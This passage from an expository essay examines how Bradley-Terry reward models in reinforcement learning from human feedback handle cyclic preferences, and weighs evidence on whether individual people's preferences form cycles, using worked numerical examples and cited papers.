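An agent can use the same idea when a person's rankings change with her circumstances. If she has a consistent ranking in each circumstance, and faces the same sets of options in all of them, the rule ranks x above y exactly when all her rankings do. The agent can act on those comparisons without knowing which ranking she has today. The adviser's rankings agree on no pair of options, so the agent would have to ask where she is.

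### What a reward model does with a cycle

An AI system that learns from people's choices usually has to turn them into a scale. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each response a number, and then train the system to produce responses with high rewards. Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

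P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x))).

Here r(x) is the reward of response x. The probability that x is preferred to y is above one half exactly when r(x) is greater than r(y), so a majority cycle would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), the same contradiction that rules out an ordinal ranking.

The formula also excludes many patterns without cycles. In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing x over y equals r(x) − r(y). If we add these log odds around any closed chain of options, the rewards cancel and the sum is zero. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a set of choice probabilities fits the model exactly if and only if all such sums are zero. The person who chooses apples over bananas 90 percent of the time, bananas over cherries 90 percent, and apples over cherries 70 percent doesn't meet this condition. Her odds in the first two pairs are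 9 to 1, so the model requires odds of 81 to 1 in the third, which means choosing apples over cherries nearly 99 percent of the time. The model can't fit her choices, even though the options she picks most often in each pair form a ranking.

One possible reason is uneven attention. If people attend less closely to some pairs, their choice probabilities for those pairs move towards one half, and the log odds may no longer cancel. Even a perfect fit wouldn't prove that the rewards match what a person wants. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives the example of a habitual preference for concise answers or familiar formats. The model can represent such a habit exactly, which makes it part of the reward.

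Suppose that P(A over B), P(B over C) and P(C over A) are all two thirds. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove that the best-fitting rewards reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses in the data. If all three pairs are equally common, each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, or half overall. The best fit therefore gives all three the same reward and predicts a probability of one half for every pair. It would give the same rewards for a person who chose by tossing a coin and for one who followed the cycle 95 percent of the time.

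Equal rewards aren't an absurd summary, since the transitive core wouldn't rank these responses either. But they depend on an even balance of comparisons. If each pair that includes A is compared twice as often as B and C are, then C wins 5/9 of its comparisons, A wins half, and B wins 4/9. The fitted rewards then rank the responses C, A, B, although no one's preferences have changed. If the data contain only comparisons of A with B and B with C, and the first response wins two thirds of the time in each, the model predicts that people would choose A over C 80 percent of the time. They would actually do so only a third of the time.

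### Methods that allow cycles

Munos and colleagues proposed dropping the scale. They train a model that takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a way of responding that no alternative beats more than half the time. For the two-thirds cycle, the equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time.

Later methods also allow cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses a general preference model that scores pairs of responses. The only restriction is that swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits the log odds into a part that fits a scale and a cyclic part. It cites Tversky's work and Butler and Pogrebna's as evidence of inconsistent human judgments.

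A person's log odds can have a circular part without her preferences forming a cycle. For the person with the 90, 90 and 70 percent choices, the log odds around the circle from apples to bananas to cherries and back are 2.20, 2.20 and −0.85. An unweighted split assigns their average, 1.18, to the circular part in each pair. That is more than the 1.02 left over for her preference for apples over bananas, even though her majority choices are transitive.

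### Within one person or across many?

These methods can be useful even if nobody's preferences form a cycle. Munos and colleagues define the preference between two responses as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. They leave open whether individuals have intransitive preferences and show that a group's preferences can form a cycle even if no member's do. In their example, three people score three responses, and the nine scores are the numbers from the lotteries that beat each other in a circle.

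| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 |

As with Condorcet's voters, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Giving each response a third of the time makes some sense for such a group, because each person gets her favourite equally often. It makes less sense for one person with a changing ranking, who would be better off if the system found out which ranking she has now. For a person whose preferences really are cyclic, it avoids favouring any of the three but doesn't help her choose one.

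Later papers often state the claim that individuals' preferences are intransitive more confidently than their sources allow. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that human preferences form cycles when different attributes dominate different comparisons, and credits Munos and colleagues with formalizing this. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) says that human preferences can't be assumed to be transitive, and cites May's 1954 study of marriage partners, in which students answered each question only once.

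The cycles that researchers study in human preference data usually come from pooling different people's answers. *TASTE* (2026) tests for cycles in the majority preferences of five raters over four AI-generated designs. If all five ranked the designs at random, the majority preferences would contain a cycle for about 21 percent of prompts. Cycles are rarer than this when raters share a taste and more common when they split into factions with different tastes. Each rater's answers form a ranking, so no single rater can have a cycle in these data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes cycles to near ties, subjective tasks with several good answers, and disagreements between groups of annotators, and it keeps the Bradley–Terry model as an approximation. Near ties could produce cycles in one person's answers, but only in the way that noise does.

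Some large datasets can't contain cycles for a given question. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, most of them from discussion sites such as Reddit. In that part of the data, one answer counts as preferred to another if it appeared later and still received a higher score. Because scores are numbers, these preferences can't form a cycle, whatever the voters' own preferences were.

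Other papers measure cycles in the choices of AI systems, but their results don't show whether people have cyclic preferences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a small Llama 3 model's comparisons of responses were intransitive in 10.8 percent of the cases examined. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles in AI feedback mainly as measurement error and acknowledges that its guarantees fail if the cycles are real. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in a language model's forced choices as the result of several coherent orderings, much as Regenwetter and colleagues did for people.

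To find out, developers would need to have the same annotator compare all three pairs among three responses, and then repeat the comparisons. An error rate of 20 percent would account for the 68 percent agreement after three days. At that rate, cycles would appear in 16 percent of triples in a single round even if everyone had a firm ranking, but the same cycle would appear in both rounds in fewer than 2 percent.
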